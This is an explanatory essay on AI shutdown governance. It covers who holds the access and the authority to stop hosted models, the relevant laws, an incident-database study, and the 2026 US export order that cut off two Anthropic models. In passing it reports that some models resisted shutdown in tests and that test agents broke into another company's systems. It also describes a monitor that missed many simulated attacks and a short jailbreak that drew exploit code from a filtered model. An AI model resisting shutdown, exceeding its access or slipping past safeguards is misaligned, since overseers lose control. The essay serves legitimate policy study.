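# Who should be able to shut down an AI system that society depends on, and how to take that power away if it is abused

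## What does it mean to shut down an AI system that society depends on?

Shutting down an AI system means stopping it, wholly or in part, from producing output or acting on other systems. This becomes a matter of public policy when hospitals, banks, public agencies and the people who defend computer networks rely on a few large models for their daily work, because a shutdown can then prevent or cause serious harm. Many of these models are hosted, meaning they run in data centres belonging to the developer or a cloud company, and customers send them requests over the internet. Anyone who can cut that connection or turn off the machines can stop the service for every customer at once.

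A hypothetical hospital network uses one hosted model to schedule nurses' shifts, draft triage notes in the emergency department, and sort alerts from its security software. These uses have real counterparts. The American Hospital Association's *AHA Response to HHS RFI on AI in Health Care* lists note-taking, scheduling and triage among the uses its members see for AI. PYMNTS's *Doctors Stop Typing as AI Takes Over the Chart* describes a Brooklyn hospital where 50 physicians, some in the emergency department, are trying software that listens to consultations and drafts the notes. Wells and Park (2026), in *AI Comes for Nursing*, follow a fictional nurse, a composite of real nurses' experiences, who had asked not to work a night shift but works it because she can find nobody on staff able to override the AI scheduling system.

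If the hospital's model stops answering at six in the evening, the triage nurses notice first. Its draft notes no longer appear, so they type their own, and the queue slows. The loss of scheduling takes longer to notice because tonight's shifts are already set. It causes trouble only when somebody calls in sick and a manager has to find a replacement by telephone. The security alerts are the worst case, since they keep arriving but nobody sorts them, and an intruder already inside the network gains time without anyone at the hospital knowing. Shutting the model down also doesn't undo what it has already done, so a shift change it sent out at 5.59 still stands, even if it was a mistake.

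### Points of interruption

In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Oren Perez (2026) identifies at least six places where someone can halt a running AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks using tools such as browsers, files and other software. A halt at any one of them is only partial. The table combines these places with a hosting company's control over its customers' accounts and over the individual capabilities it offers them.

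| Point of interruption | What stops | What carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Answering requests | All new output from the model | Instructions already on their way; the programs that were calling the model |
| User accounts | Service to one customer or group | Service to everyone else |
| A single capability | One kind of task, such as finding software flaws | All other uses |
| Connected tools | The system's reach into, say, the shift roster | The program, which may retry or take another route |
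| The server running the agent's program | That agent's work | The model, for its other users; a copy of the program started elsewhere |
| Computing power | Any model running on the processors in question | Copies on other processors |
| The data centre | Everything in the building, related or not | Effects already produced outside it |

Most entries above the data centre can serve as graduated measures, which are steps short of full shutdown. Slowing a system down is another. For example, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it used filters that sent questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model and let the rest through. But a partial stop requires the operator to be able to separate what must stop from what can continue. When the US government told Anthropic that same month to bar foreign nationals from two models, the company could not sort its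 users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

The action at the bottom of the table is simple but has broad consequences. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, told USA Today that stopping AI in one building could be "trivially easy", by pulling a plug or blocking internet access. But he said everything else running in that data centre would stop too. Perez adds that a power cut may destroy the logs that investigators would need afterwards, and that it does not undo anything the system has already done elsewhere.

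A model on its own only produces text. A separate program, called the harness, runs on a server, passes the model's output to tools and feeds the results back. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, told USA Today that a harness can be 20 to 30 lines of code, can run anywhere on the internet, and can switch to another company's model when the first one stops responding. He concluded that only shutting down the whole internet would guarantee a stop. That seems right for a program that nobody can locate, but too strong for the hospital, whose technicians know where their program runs and which accounts it uses. The program is conventional software, as Perez points out, and the technicians can stop it by revoking its credentials or closing its connection, whatever the model produces. Being able to switch models easily also helps the hospital, which would want a fallback,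 meaning another system or a manual procedure that keeps a service running during a shutdown.

All of this assumes that someone hosts the model for its users. Some developers instead publish their models' weights, the numbers that a model acquires in training and that largely determine what it does. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model on their own machines, without the developer's accounts, servers or filters. The developer can withdraw the official download, but that does not affect existing copies. The essay *Can't we just unplug it?* argues more generally that software is inherently easy to copy, so people are likely to replicate AI systems well before any system tries to replicate itself. California's S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", but only of the model and the derivatives under their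 control. A hospital that runs a published model on its own servers controls whether that copy is shut down, which protects the hospital from a reckless or malicious developer. But it also means that no one can stop every copy if the model turns out to be dangerous.

### Three powers in one word

The word "switch" covers three separate powers that different people may hold. Shutdown access is the practical ability to stop an AI system, wholly or in part, through credentials, keys, infrastructure or physical control. Shutdown authority is the legal or institutional right to order a stop, whether or not one can carry it out. The third power is the right to restart the system. Restoration is the decision and process of returning a stopped system to service. A holder is any person or institution with shutdown access, shutdown authority or both.

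Aviation illustrates the difference between the authority to stop a system, the practical ability to stop it, and the process for restarting it. In March 2019, after two crashes, the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX. The agency had the authority, while the airlines and their pilots controlled the aircraft. Perez stresses that the order set no date for the fleet's return, and that the agency lifted it in November 2020 only after specifying the repairs each aircraft needed before it could fly again. He finds no counterpart to that sequence in the governance of AI. The hospital network would quickly feel the effects of this gap. A technician at the cloud company might be able to stop the model in seconds without the authority to do so, while a minister might have the authority but lack the password. Once either had acted, the hospital would need to know who could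 authorize restoring the service.

Perez also offers some evidence on which power tends to be missing. He had two language models from different laboratories classify about 1,400 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, and analyzed 1,213 of them. Nobody stopped the system in roughly 80% of those cases. That figure may overstate how often systems go unstopped, since a system that someone stops in time may never cause an incident worth reporting. Where a stop was possible but absent, the missing element was mostly legal or institutional when the harm was informational, economic or societal, and mostly technical when the harm was physical or came from an agent. This split between missing authority and missing access is more useful, because it implies that a law granting the right to stop a system would do little if nobody can physically halt it.

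Holders can also share these powers, or lose them. Under threshold control, at least *k* of *n* holders must agree before an action takes effect. If the threshold is three of five, two holders cannot act without a third. Interim suspension temporarily removes a holder's access during an investigation of suspected abuse. Revocation is the lasting removal of access or authority.

### Four questions and four kinds of stop

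Perez asks four questions about any arrangement for stopping a machine: what can be interrupted, who may interrupt it, what evidence justifies a stop, and whose knowledge counts in judging that evidence. Access and authority answer the first two. The other two matter because the person who sees the danger often lacks the power to stop the machine. After a 2012 fire at a Chevron refinery in Richmond, California, the state required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown on safety grounds, but let only the qualified operator in charge of the unit order one.

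He then sorts stops into four kinds. The simplest is the emergency stop on an escalator. The hazard is visible, the red button is within reach, anyone may press it, and pressing it is generally safe. People who talk about a "kill switch" for AI are imagining this kind of stop.

Stopping a process plant, such as a refinery or a chemical works, can be dangerous because the running process keeps heat, pressure and reactive material under control. Cutting the power or closing a valve without regard to the state of the process can cause the kind of accident the shutdown was meant to prevent, such as a runaway reaction, a burst vessel or a cloud of toxic gas. Engineers therefore design the shutdown in advance as a sequence. Operators respond to an alarm first. If a reading still crosses its limit, sensors and automatic valves shut the plant down in a set order, with relief valves and physical containment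 as further protection. US law allows for operations to be brought to an end "in a safe and orderly manner" even when a court halts a workplace because of imminent danger.

The sequence aims to reach a safe state, in which the stopped system and whatever depends on it do no further harm. Switching a system off does not guarantee this. In July 2013, a parked train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil stood on a slope above Lac-Mégantic in Quebec, held partly by hand brakes and partly by air brakes that needed a running locomotive. When the locomotive caught fire, firefighters cut its fuel and switched off its electrical breakers, as railway instructions directed. The air brakes then lost pressure, the train rolled into the town, and 47 people died. Stopping an AI system can similarly leave scheduled tasks and half-finished instructions that someone must close one by one. In the hospital,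 stopping the system halfway through reassigning the night shift could leave a ward with two rosters or none.

Railways are an example of the third kind, in which stopping one part always affects others. Stopping one train changes what the trains behind it can safely do, so the signal has to reach drivers and controllers who can coordinate a response. On current carriages, a passenger who pulls the alarm between stations alerts the driver rather than applying the brakes, and the driver decides whether to stop there or continue to the next platform.

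Agentic AI, the fourth kind, combines these difficulties. An agent runs across a model, a harness, cloud servers and outside services, and the firms behind them can each stop a part of it. Some models have also interfered with shutdown in tests, which is a separate problem from the question of which humans control the switch. Perez does not treat the four kinds as a strict ranking, which is sensible given the hospital's model. Even if that model never resisted shutdown, it would have to be shut down in an orderly way, like a plant, and with coordination, like a railway.

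### Degrees of social embedding

An AI system is socially embedded if essential services or many people depend on it, so that stopping it causes harm. How embedded it is depends on how many people or services rely on it, how quickly its loss causes harm, and how hard it is to replace.

Published figures mostly measure the first. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026) examined the 2,784 US hospitals that used records software from Epic, the country's largest vendor, in June 2025. Of these, 62.6% belonged to health systems that had adopted AI note-taking or were installing it, and three products accounted for more than 80% of the installations. More recently, *U.S. Hospitals Race to Adapt as Generative AI Takes Hold* (Garewal, 2026) reports an American Medical Association survey that found 81% of physicians had adopted AI.

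An AI system can be widely used without society depending on it. A note-taking tool has many users, but losing it does little immediate harm because a doctor can type the notes instead. A model that sorts security alerts for a single hospital serves far fewer people, but losing it could cause harm within minutes, and the staff who once did the work may have left. A rule that measured how embedded a system is by user numbers alone would protect the note-taking tool over the security model.

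Replacing an AI system can also be harder than it seems. On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, which come from rival companies, failed within about half an hour of one another. According to International Business Times Australia's *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*, the coding tool Cursor, which uses models from several providers, also failed and attributed its outage to the problems at Grok and Claude. These outages were accidental and lasted hours, and the 340,000 reports were complaints, not injuries. But they show that having several suppliers doesn't guarantee that one of them will be working.

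When society depends on an AI system, shutting it down becomes more politically difficult as well as more damaging. *Can't we just unplug it?* points out that anything a shutdown would damage is valuable to someone, who then has a reason to oppose it. People may therefore disagree about whether to shut the system down.

### Two opposite errors

Wrongful activation is a shutdown made without good cause, through malice, error or deception. Failure to stop occurs when a shutdown is justified but the people who hold the shutdown power cannot or will not act.

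Even an escalator's stop button can go unused in an emergency or be pressed without good reason. In February 2026 a man fell at the foot of an escalator in a Boston-area station and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. Washington's transit authority once chose not to publicise its escalator stop buttons because it feared that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It ordered prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider.

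Trained people with a clear duty to stop also fail to do so. Perez cites a finding that pilots abandon only about 3% of unstable landing approaches, though the rules require them to go around again. AI companies also have a commercial reason not to stop. A company that shuts off a data centre risks liability and angry customers, Vermeer told USA Today, and if it faces no penalty for leaving a dangerous system running, shutting it off may never be rational.

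The remedies conflict. If one more person can stop the hospital's model without anyone else's approval, a dangerous fault is less likely to run all night, but someone is more likely to shut down triage and security without good cause.

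## Who can shut down such a system today?

Five parties could stop the hospital network's model or order someone else to stop it: the developer, the cloud company whose machines it runs on, the hospital, a government agency and a court. Perez's incident study gives a rough idea of who acts in practice. He found 241 cases in which a system was halted. Private organisations made the decision in 76, agencies ordered a stop in 58, courts ordered one in 41, and a platform or cloud company cut the system off in 34. A technical cutoff inside the system, which is a kill switch in the strict sense, stopped it in only 32.

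### The developer

The developer of a hosted model has the widest power to shut it down. The developer can close one customer's account, disable a capability or stop answering requests altogether, without asking a court or regulator first. Doing any of these takes little time, but noticing the need can take much longer, at least when the danger comes from the system's own behaviour.

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then rewrote its emergency procedure, and Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes the new version. An AI monitor reads the agents' reasoning and alerts staff, who must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI says this monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.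 Anthropic's test of its own monitoring is a reason to be cautious about such estimates, because the monitor missed 20 of 40 simulated attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight every time.

Customers have little say in whether a provider suspends service. Anthropic's standard terms, quoted in a law firm's article on the legal-news site Mondaq, let the company suspend service if the law prohibits it or if providing it would become materially more expensive. Anthropic accepts "no liability for any damage, liabilities, losses" that result. A hospital could lose its triage notes and alert sorting because serving it had become more expensive, even if the system was safe, and would have only the remedies it had negotiated beforehand. According to the article, such negotiation is likely to succeed mainly in large outsourcing deals.

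### Developers' safety frameworks

Many large developers publish a safety framework, a document that says which dangers the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. *Deployment corrections* (2023) was an early argument for extending such plans to models already in service. It recommended that developers build the capacity to restrict a released model, beginning with measures such as blocking particular users. It excluded openly published models because nobody could enforce most of these restrictions on them.

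Frontier developers' safety frameworks mostly cover decisions made before a model is running. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the research nonprofit METR, compares twelve of them and finds that nine set conditions for halting plans to deploy a model and eight for halting its development. Perez read later versions and concluded that no frontier developer's framework provides for halting a model already running.

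Perez's conclusion fits the three main documents he examined. Anthropic's version 3.4, effective in July 2026, commits the company to delaying development and deployment in two of three scenarios about what its competitors are doing. Google DeepMind's version 3.1, from April 2026, allows the company to withhold a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, but the company makes that judgment before release. OpenAI's version 2, from April 2025, commits the company to halting further development of a model that reaches its "Critical" danger level until the company has specified adequate safeguards. For Microsoft, Perez used a general standard from 2022, which lists discontinuing a system as one of three options if evidence shows that the system is unfit for its purpose. He did not include Microsoft's separate framework for frontier models, which METR did include.

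His conclusion is too broad to apply to all frontier developers, though. xAI (2026), which he did not survey, published a framework effective 30 June that covers systems in operation. Under it, the company may fully shut down a system until it has a more targeted response, if letting the system run would "materially and unjustifiably increase the likelihood of a risk". It may also revoke the accounts of users involved in an incident. xAI has told the public that it might stop a running model, which is more than its rivals' frameworks do, but it has not committed to stopping one.

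Developers that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models commit to restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model if its systemic risks are unacceptable. However, each developer decides for itself what counts as unacceptable.

### The cloud company

A cloud company's power to shut down an AI system depends on whose software it hosts. Perez notes that an agent's model and its harness, the program that drives it, usually run on different firms' servers. The hospital's cloud company could therefore shut down the hospital's harness, but the model would keep answering requests from other machines. The developer's cloud company, which hosts the model, could cut off every customer at once.

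A cloud company can stop an AI system as fast as it can suspend an account or switch off a machine. Its right to do so comes mainly from its contracts. None of the AI laws in force that Perez surveyed covers servers, processors or the power supply. These laws therefore don't require cloud companies to maintain a way to stop a dangerous model, or give any agency a specific power to order them to use one. Perez also warns that being able to block someone's software doesn't establish a legal right to block it. US courts have ruled differently in disputes over unwanted access to computers, and he expects arguments about blocking AI agents to start with those cases.

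People harmed by a shutdown may have nobody to complain to. For example, if a developer rents its machines from a cloud company, a hospital that uses the developer's AI system may have no contract with the cloud company. Hosting a model in the UK gives British customers some legal advantages, according to Mondaq, but a foreign technology company can still connect to the data centre and shut the service down.

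Chip makers could also gain the power to shut down AI systems. Export controls currently restrict who can acquire advanced processors, but not how the owner runs them. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed chips that would work only with a valid authorisation. Axios reports that versions of the technology exist but would need hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them. If a regulator or manufacturer had to renew each authorisation, it could shut down a hospital's model by letting the authorisation expire.

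### The business that uses the system

The hospital has narrower access than the developer but can choose more precisely what to shut off. Its technicians can disconnect the model from the shift roster and leave triage running. Commercial products now offer this kind of control. The "Agent Kill Switch" from MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, lets an operator halt one request, one session, one agent or an entire company account, then blocks the credentials the agent needs to continue.

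Security specialists interviewed for IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* recommend preparing for this by giving each agent its own identity, separate from that of the employee who launched it. The hospital can then revoke one agent's access without locking out a nurse. They also suggest credentials that expire after a set time, so no agent runs indefinitely. That is sensible for an agent with a short task, but the tool sorting security alerts would stop overnight if nobody renewed its credential.

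The hospital can stop its own use of the model but can't make the developer withdraw it, and the developer can withdraw it over the hospital's objection. IT Brew raises the question of whether the vendor or the customer's chief information officer should shut off AI that is built into business software. In most cases each of them has a different way to do so.

The hospital also can't easily tell when it should stop using the system. Perez compares it with an airline, which doesn't build its aircraft but has engineers and flight data it can use to challenge the manufacturer. Banks and hospitals often see an AI system go wrong before its developer does, but they can't inspect the model and have to rely on the developer's account of what happened.

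### Government agencies

Agencies can move quickly when a law gives them a specific power. Their emergency orders generally take effect without a judge's approval first, and a company that objects must seek review afterwards. In 2023 California's motor-vehicle department suspended the permits of Cruise, a driverless-taxi company, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. The same year the federal road-safety regulator recalled two million Teslas over their automated steering. The recall was carried out through a software update that added warnings and restrictions, and the cars stayed on the road. A hospital that depends on an AI system would want something closer to the Tesla recall, which changed the dangerous function and kept the service running.

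The United States has no comparable power for AI in general. Perez found no American AI-specific instrument that authorises anyone to halt a running system, which helps explain why the government used export controls against two Anthropic models in June 2026. California and New York have passed laws that require large developers to report critical safety incidents, within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Neither law authorises the office that receives the report to interrupt the model.

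Agencies also have trouble checking whether a system has been shut down. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection regulator, ordered the photo company Everalbum to delete face-recognition models built from pictures it had used without proper consent. An outsider can't easily confirm that a company has deleted every copy of a model, so the order relied on Everalbum's own sworn statement.

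### Courts

A court can order a company to stop a system or cancel an agency's order to stop one, but only if someone brings a case. Of the 41 court-ordered stops that Perez counted, 28 rested on public law, such as constitutional or human-rights claims, and 13 on private law, such as contract. In 2022, for example, a Brazilian court halted face recognition in São Paulo's metro.

Courts can issue urgent temporary orders, but US federal courts require more than a possibility of irreparable harm, and a case can take years to resolve. When LinkedIn blocked hiQ, a company that collected data from its pages, hiQ won a preliminary order against the block and kept it through two appeals. LinkedIn prevailed more than five years after the dispute began. A hospital suing to regain access to its AI model might win an early order, but it couldn't rely on winning one when planning patient care.

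A company that gets a government shutdown order blocked in court may still face a second one. After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, the US Department of the Interior ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling. A judge suspended the order because the department had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The department withdrew it and issued another with the same effect. An appeals court later held that this was not contempt, because the judge had blocked only the first order. By the same reasoning, an agency could issue a new order to shut down an AI service that a court had reopened.

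### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the most detailed law on the subject. High-risk systems are those used where errors could seriously affect people's health, safety or rights. The Act divides the power to stop them among four actors, three of which are private.

Article 14(4)(e) requires the provider, usually the company that puts the system on the market, to design it so that the person overseeing it can interrupt it with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" and bring it to a halt in a safe state. The Act does not define a safe state or specify who may order the overseer to press the button and on what evidence. It also gives no public authority the power to press it.

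Under Article 20, a provider with reason to think its system breaks the Act's rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and must tell the businesses using it. The provider judges whether the rules have been broken. It doesn't have to show anyone that the system has stopped running.

If the hospital's triage tool counts as high-risk, Article 26(5) requires the hospital to suspend use of the tool once it has reason to think the tool may be dangerous even when staff follow the instructions. The hospital must also notify the provider and the national authority. But the provider writes the instructions, and the hospital has no independent way to examine the model. The Act doesn't specify under what conditions the hospital may start using the tool again.

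Articles 79 to 82 give powers to the national market-surveillance authority, which polices unsafe products. Under Article 79, if the authority finds that a system breaks the rules and presents a risk, it must order the company responsible to fix, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. If the company fails to do so, the authority must impose restrictions itself. If those restrictions are found to be justified, Article 81 requires every other member state to restrict the system too. Article 82 lets the authority require "all appropriate measures" to remove the risk from a system that is dangerous even though it follows all the rules. These powers can reach a running system because the Act's definition of a recall includes disabling a system's use. But Perez points out that they are powers over products on the market, with no link to the stop button in Article 14. The deadline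 could also leave a model corrupting triage notes for 15 working days.

High-risk AI systems do not yet have to include a stop button. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Those duties include Articles 14, 20 and 26. Perez says Article 82 applies from 2 August 2026. If so, an authority may have power over a dangerous system for more than a year before the provider has to make it stoppable.

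Under Article 93, the European Commission can also require the developer of a general-purpose model, such as the one the hospital uses, to restrict, withdraw or recall it. The Commission can fine a developer that fails to comply up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company that puts its own name on somebody else's high-risk system, or substantially modifies it, becomes that system's provider. If a software vendor sells a triage tool under its own brand, the vendor may therefore have the legal duty to disable the tool, while the developer still has the practical ability to stop the underlying model.

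### Korea's emergency shutdown

Article 60 of Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, which dates from 2020 and is in force, is simpler and potentially faster. The head of any central government agency may ask a developer, provider or user to activate an "emergency shutdown" if necessary to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The recipient must comply unless they have good cause not to.

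Several gaps could make Korea's emergency shutdown hard to use. Article 60 lets the science minister publish standards for an emergency shutdown and recommend that companies adopt them, but not require them to, so a company might receive a lawful request to use a mechanism it never built. The article also doesn't specify which agency leads if two disagree, or which company should act when several control parts of the system, and it doesn't provide for restoring the system afterward. Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, adds no power to stop a running system. It mentions the emergency shutdown once, to fund research into how one might work.

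### Forty governance instruments

Perez surveyed forty instruments to see how typical these laws are. They include national, regional and international rules whose main purpose is to govern AI systems or services, as well as technical standards and company frameworks. He left out laws that only ban certain outputs and laws on older activities that now involve AI, such as vehicle codes. He doesn't claim to cover every jurisdiction.

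Seven of the forty contain a binding requirement to stop a system or service, a power to order that it be stopped, or a duty to make stopping it possible. They are the EU's AI Act, two Korean laws, two sets of Chinese rules, Vietnam's AI law and a Californian law on labelling AI-generated content. Only the EU Act, Vietnam's law and the older Korean law apply to a system in operation. The Chinese rules target services. California's law requires a developer to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of learning that the customer has altered the system so that it can no longer label its output. The system keeps running for everyone else.

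The count of seven in forty slightly understates how common stopping duties are in law. Thirteen of the forty are American state laws on companion chatbots, which all address much the same problem and contain no stopping duty. Counting them as one would make it seven in 28. The forty also include company policies and voluntary codes, which cannot impose a binding legal duty.

None of the forty measures provides for stopping an agent at several points at once, or sets out the order in which to stop them. None states who may authorise a return to service or what they would need to prove. Only one Chinese measure requires a provider to keep records when it stops a service over a security threat. Vietnam comes closest to allocating responsibility fully. Developers and providers there must fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident, and a state agency can require suspension if necessary.

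The instruments also rely heavily on what the developer knows. Under the EU Act, a patient can complain to the market-surveillance authority, but the authority only has to take the complaint into account. A nurse who noticed errors in the triage notes would have less formal standing than the refinery worker in California who can recommend a shutdown.

### The incident study

Perez's incident study used the database as of May 2026, when it held 1,480 incidents dating back to 2003. He used 80 of them to develop his coding rules, and fixed the rules before two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classified the other 1,400. He also registered his method for settling the models' disagreements before applying it to the whole set, though he had already looked at disagreements in a preview of 200 cases. He then dropped 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to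 the harm, leaving 1,213.

In 972 of the incidents (80%), no one stopped the system. In 340 of these, someone could have stopped it but didn't. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but either the legal authority or the technical means was missing. The table breaks those 632 down by type of harm.

| Type of harm | Cases lacking legal authority | Cases lacking technical means | Share lacking authority |
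|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical | 13 | 51 | 20% |

Authority was the missing element in only 14% of cases involving agents and other highly autonomous systems. Perez did not plan this breakdown in advance and presents it as exploratory.

The database is built from reported incidents and overrepresents recent and visible ones. Machine coding adds errors. The two models agreed in about 80% of cases on what had stopped a system, but in only about 60% on whether a stop had been feasible. Both models can also make the same mistake. Perez rechecked 24 cases on which they had agreed, chosen because they were difficult or important, and changed the coding of five.

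The finding that authority is usually what's missing, in 506 of the 632 cases, depends heavily on one coding rule. The rule classified deepfakes and similar content spread through online platforms as a legal gap, on the grounds that victims mainly lacked a right to have the material removed. Perez tested the rule by reversing the 78 cases in which he had used it to settle a disagreement, and the share lacking authority fell from 80% to between 68% and 77%. That test covers only part of the rule's influence, because Claude cited the same rule in its reasoning for 331 of the 506 cases, and the test left most of those unchanged.

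An unused stop is also hard to distinguish from a missing one. If an operator could have switched off its own system but had no legal duty to, one coder might say that a stop was available and another that nobody had the authority to require it. The two models classified 273 of the 972 cases differently on this point. The hospital's model would be such a case, because its developer can always turn it off, but there might be nobody with the authority to make the developer do so.

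## What happened when the US government cut off two Anthropic models in June 2026?

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department stopped two running Anthropic models using its power over exports, not a law written for that purpose. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, by the law professor Rozenshtein (2026), identifies this as the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model. The order applied only to foreign nationals, but within hours nobody could use either model. The public model stayed off for 19 days.

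### Release and withdrawal

On 9 June Anthropic released one underlying model in two versions. Claude Fable 5, which had filters, was for the public. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) rates Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Fable's safeguards therefore kept that ability from the general public.

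Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a jailbreak, a way past a model's safeguards. According to Kahn (2026), it took only the words "Fix this code." Fable pointed out several flaws in a piece of software and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

The government learned of Amazon's report. At 5.21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that Anthropic would need a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model anywhere in the world, and would face criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. The restriction applied "until further notice", and Lutnick did not explain why it was necessary.

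The order took effect immediately. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone and left its other models running. Anthropic had 90 minutes to take Fable down, according to an Axios report cited by Perez.

Lutnick claimed shutdown authority under export law, and Anthropic had the shutdown access. The threat of prosecution was enough to make Anthropic use it. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised developers and their customers to consider whether they now need controls based on users' nationality. A hospital with such controls would have to record the citizenship of every nurse who reads a triage note, and perhaps share it with the developer. These records would make a future order narrower, but staff would lose some privacy. They would also make it easier for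 a government to cut off only foreigners.

### The legal route

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control exports of sensitive goods and technology. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security does this through the Export Administration Regulations. Under these regulations, if a company in Ohio releases controlled technology to a French engineer who works there on a temporary visa, the release counts as an export to France. Lawyers call this a deemed export, and it is how an export order could apply to people inside the United States.

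The bureau normally proposes new controls publicly and invites comments before adopting them. With an "is informed" letter, it can skip that process and tell one company that it needs a licence for a particular item. The requirement binds the company immediately. Rozenshtein notes that the bureau had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

The Anthropic letter was still secret when he wrote on 15 June, but he correctly inferred that the department had taken this route. Bloomberg published the letter the next day, and an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog identifies it as an "is informed" requirement under Part 744 of the regulations. Perez, writing in October, is out of date in calling the directive unpublished, though the government did not disclose any specific national-security finding.

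In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), members of Congress said they understood the order to rest on section 744.22(b) and to draw on powers over "emerging and foundational technologies". HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*, a reposted news item, names the section of the 2018 Act that allows interim controls on such technologies. According to News Times, the letter also cited laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence. None of this explains why the order had to cover citizens of allied countries. Officials may have feared that an adversary's agents would pose as someone else, but Lutnick didn't say so.

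He also didn't need another department's agreement. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through an interagency review and that the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026). One department could therefore cut off a model worldwide without publishing a rule, giving a reason or consulting anyone else in government.

### Is using a model remotely an export?

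An export licence requirement applies only if the company is exporting something. With a hosted model, it isn't clear what the export would be, and Rozenshtein considers three possibilities.

The first is the model's weights, which fit export law best because they are the technology itself. The Biden administration briefly put model weights on the control list, until President Trump rescinded the rule. But a hosted model's weights never leave the developer's servers, so controlling them would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, including some of the researchers best placed to fix the flaw.

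The second possibility is that the export is the model's output. The regulations define technology to include information necessary for developing or using controlled items, which include some tools for cyberattacks. If Fable explained to a foreign user how to build such a tool, its answer could arguably count as an export. But this would cover only dangerous answers, so it would not obviously justify barring a foreign doctor from asking for a summary of a patient's notes.

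The broadest possibility is that any use of the running model is an export, but Rozenshtein doubts this. Export controls have not traditionally applied when foreigners use American software over the internet. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend them to remote use of controlled technology, which it would have had less reason to do if existing law already covered such use. However, the vote is evidence of what legislators believed, and a court could still read the existing rules more broadly.

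Without a clear rule on remote use, the government would have to justify a blanket ban as a precaution. It would need to argue that Fable's filters were too weak to stop dangerous answers from reaching foreign users, so only a ban on all foreign use would work. The legal question therefore depends partly on how effective the filters were, which the two sides disputed.

Anthropic obeyed the order without contesting whether access to a model counts as an export. The government still treated access as an export when it relaxed the order two weeks later. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* quotes the second letter, which lifted the licence requirement for "deemed exports" of Mythos 5 to listed organisations. According to the article, it is debatable whether existing law supports treating access this way.

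### How serious was the flaw?

David Sacks, a Trump adviser and former White House AI czar, gave the government's side in a post on X the day after the order. Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak* reports his claim that a trusted partner of both the company and the government had found a way through the guardrails separating Fable from the unrestricted abilities of Mythos. According to Sacks, the administration asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and acted "reluctantly" only after he declined. Sacks also said that Anthropic had itself promoted Mythos as a "cyberweapon" in need of regulation, so he could not see how the company could call a jailbreak of it anything but serious (New Kerala, 2026).

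Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued on the evening of the order, described the technique as narrow. The company said it had exposed a few minor flaws that were already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without any jailbreak. It also said no tester had found a universal jailbreak, one that opens up a wide range of dangerous abilities. The company argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, no frontier developer could release anything.

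Anthropic's later testing supports much of this. The company reported that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, found the same flaws as Fable. Every model it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit. If so, foreign attackers barred from Fable could still get everything the jailbreak had offered from other models. But Anthropic ran these tests itself, and it had not mentioned in its statement of 12 June that Fable wrote exploit code.

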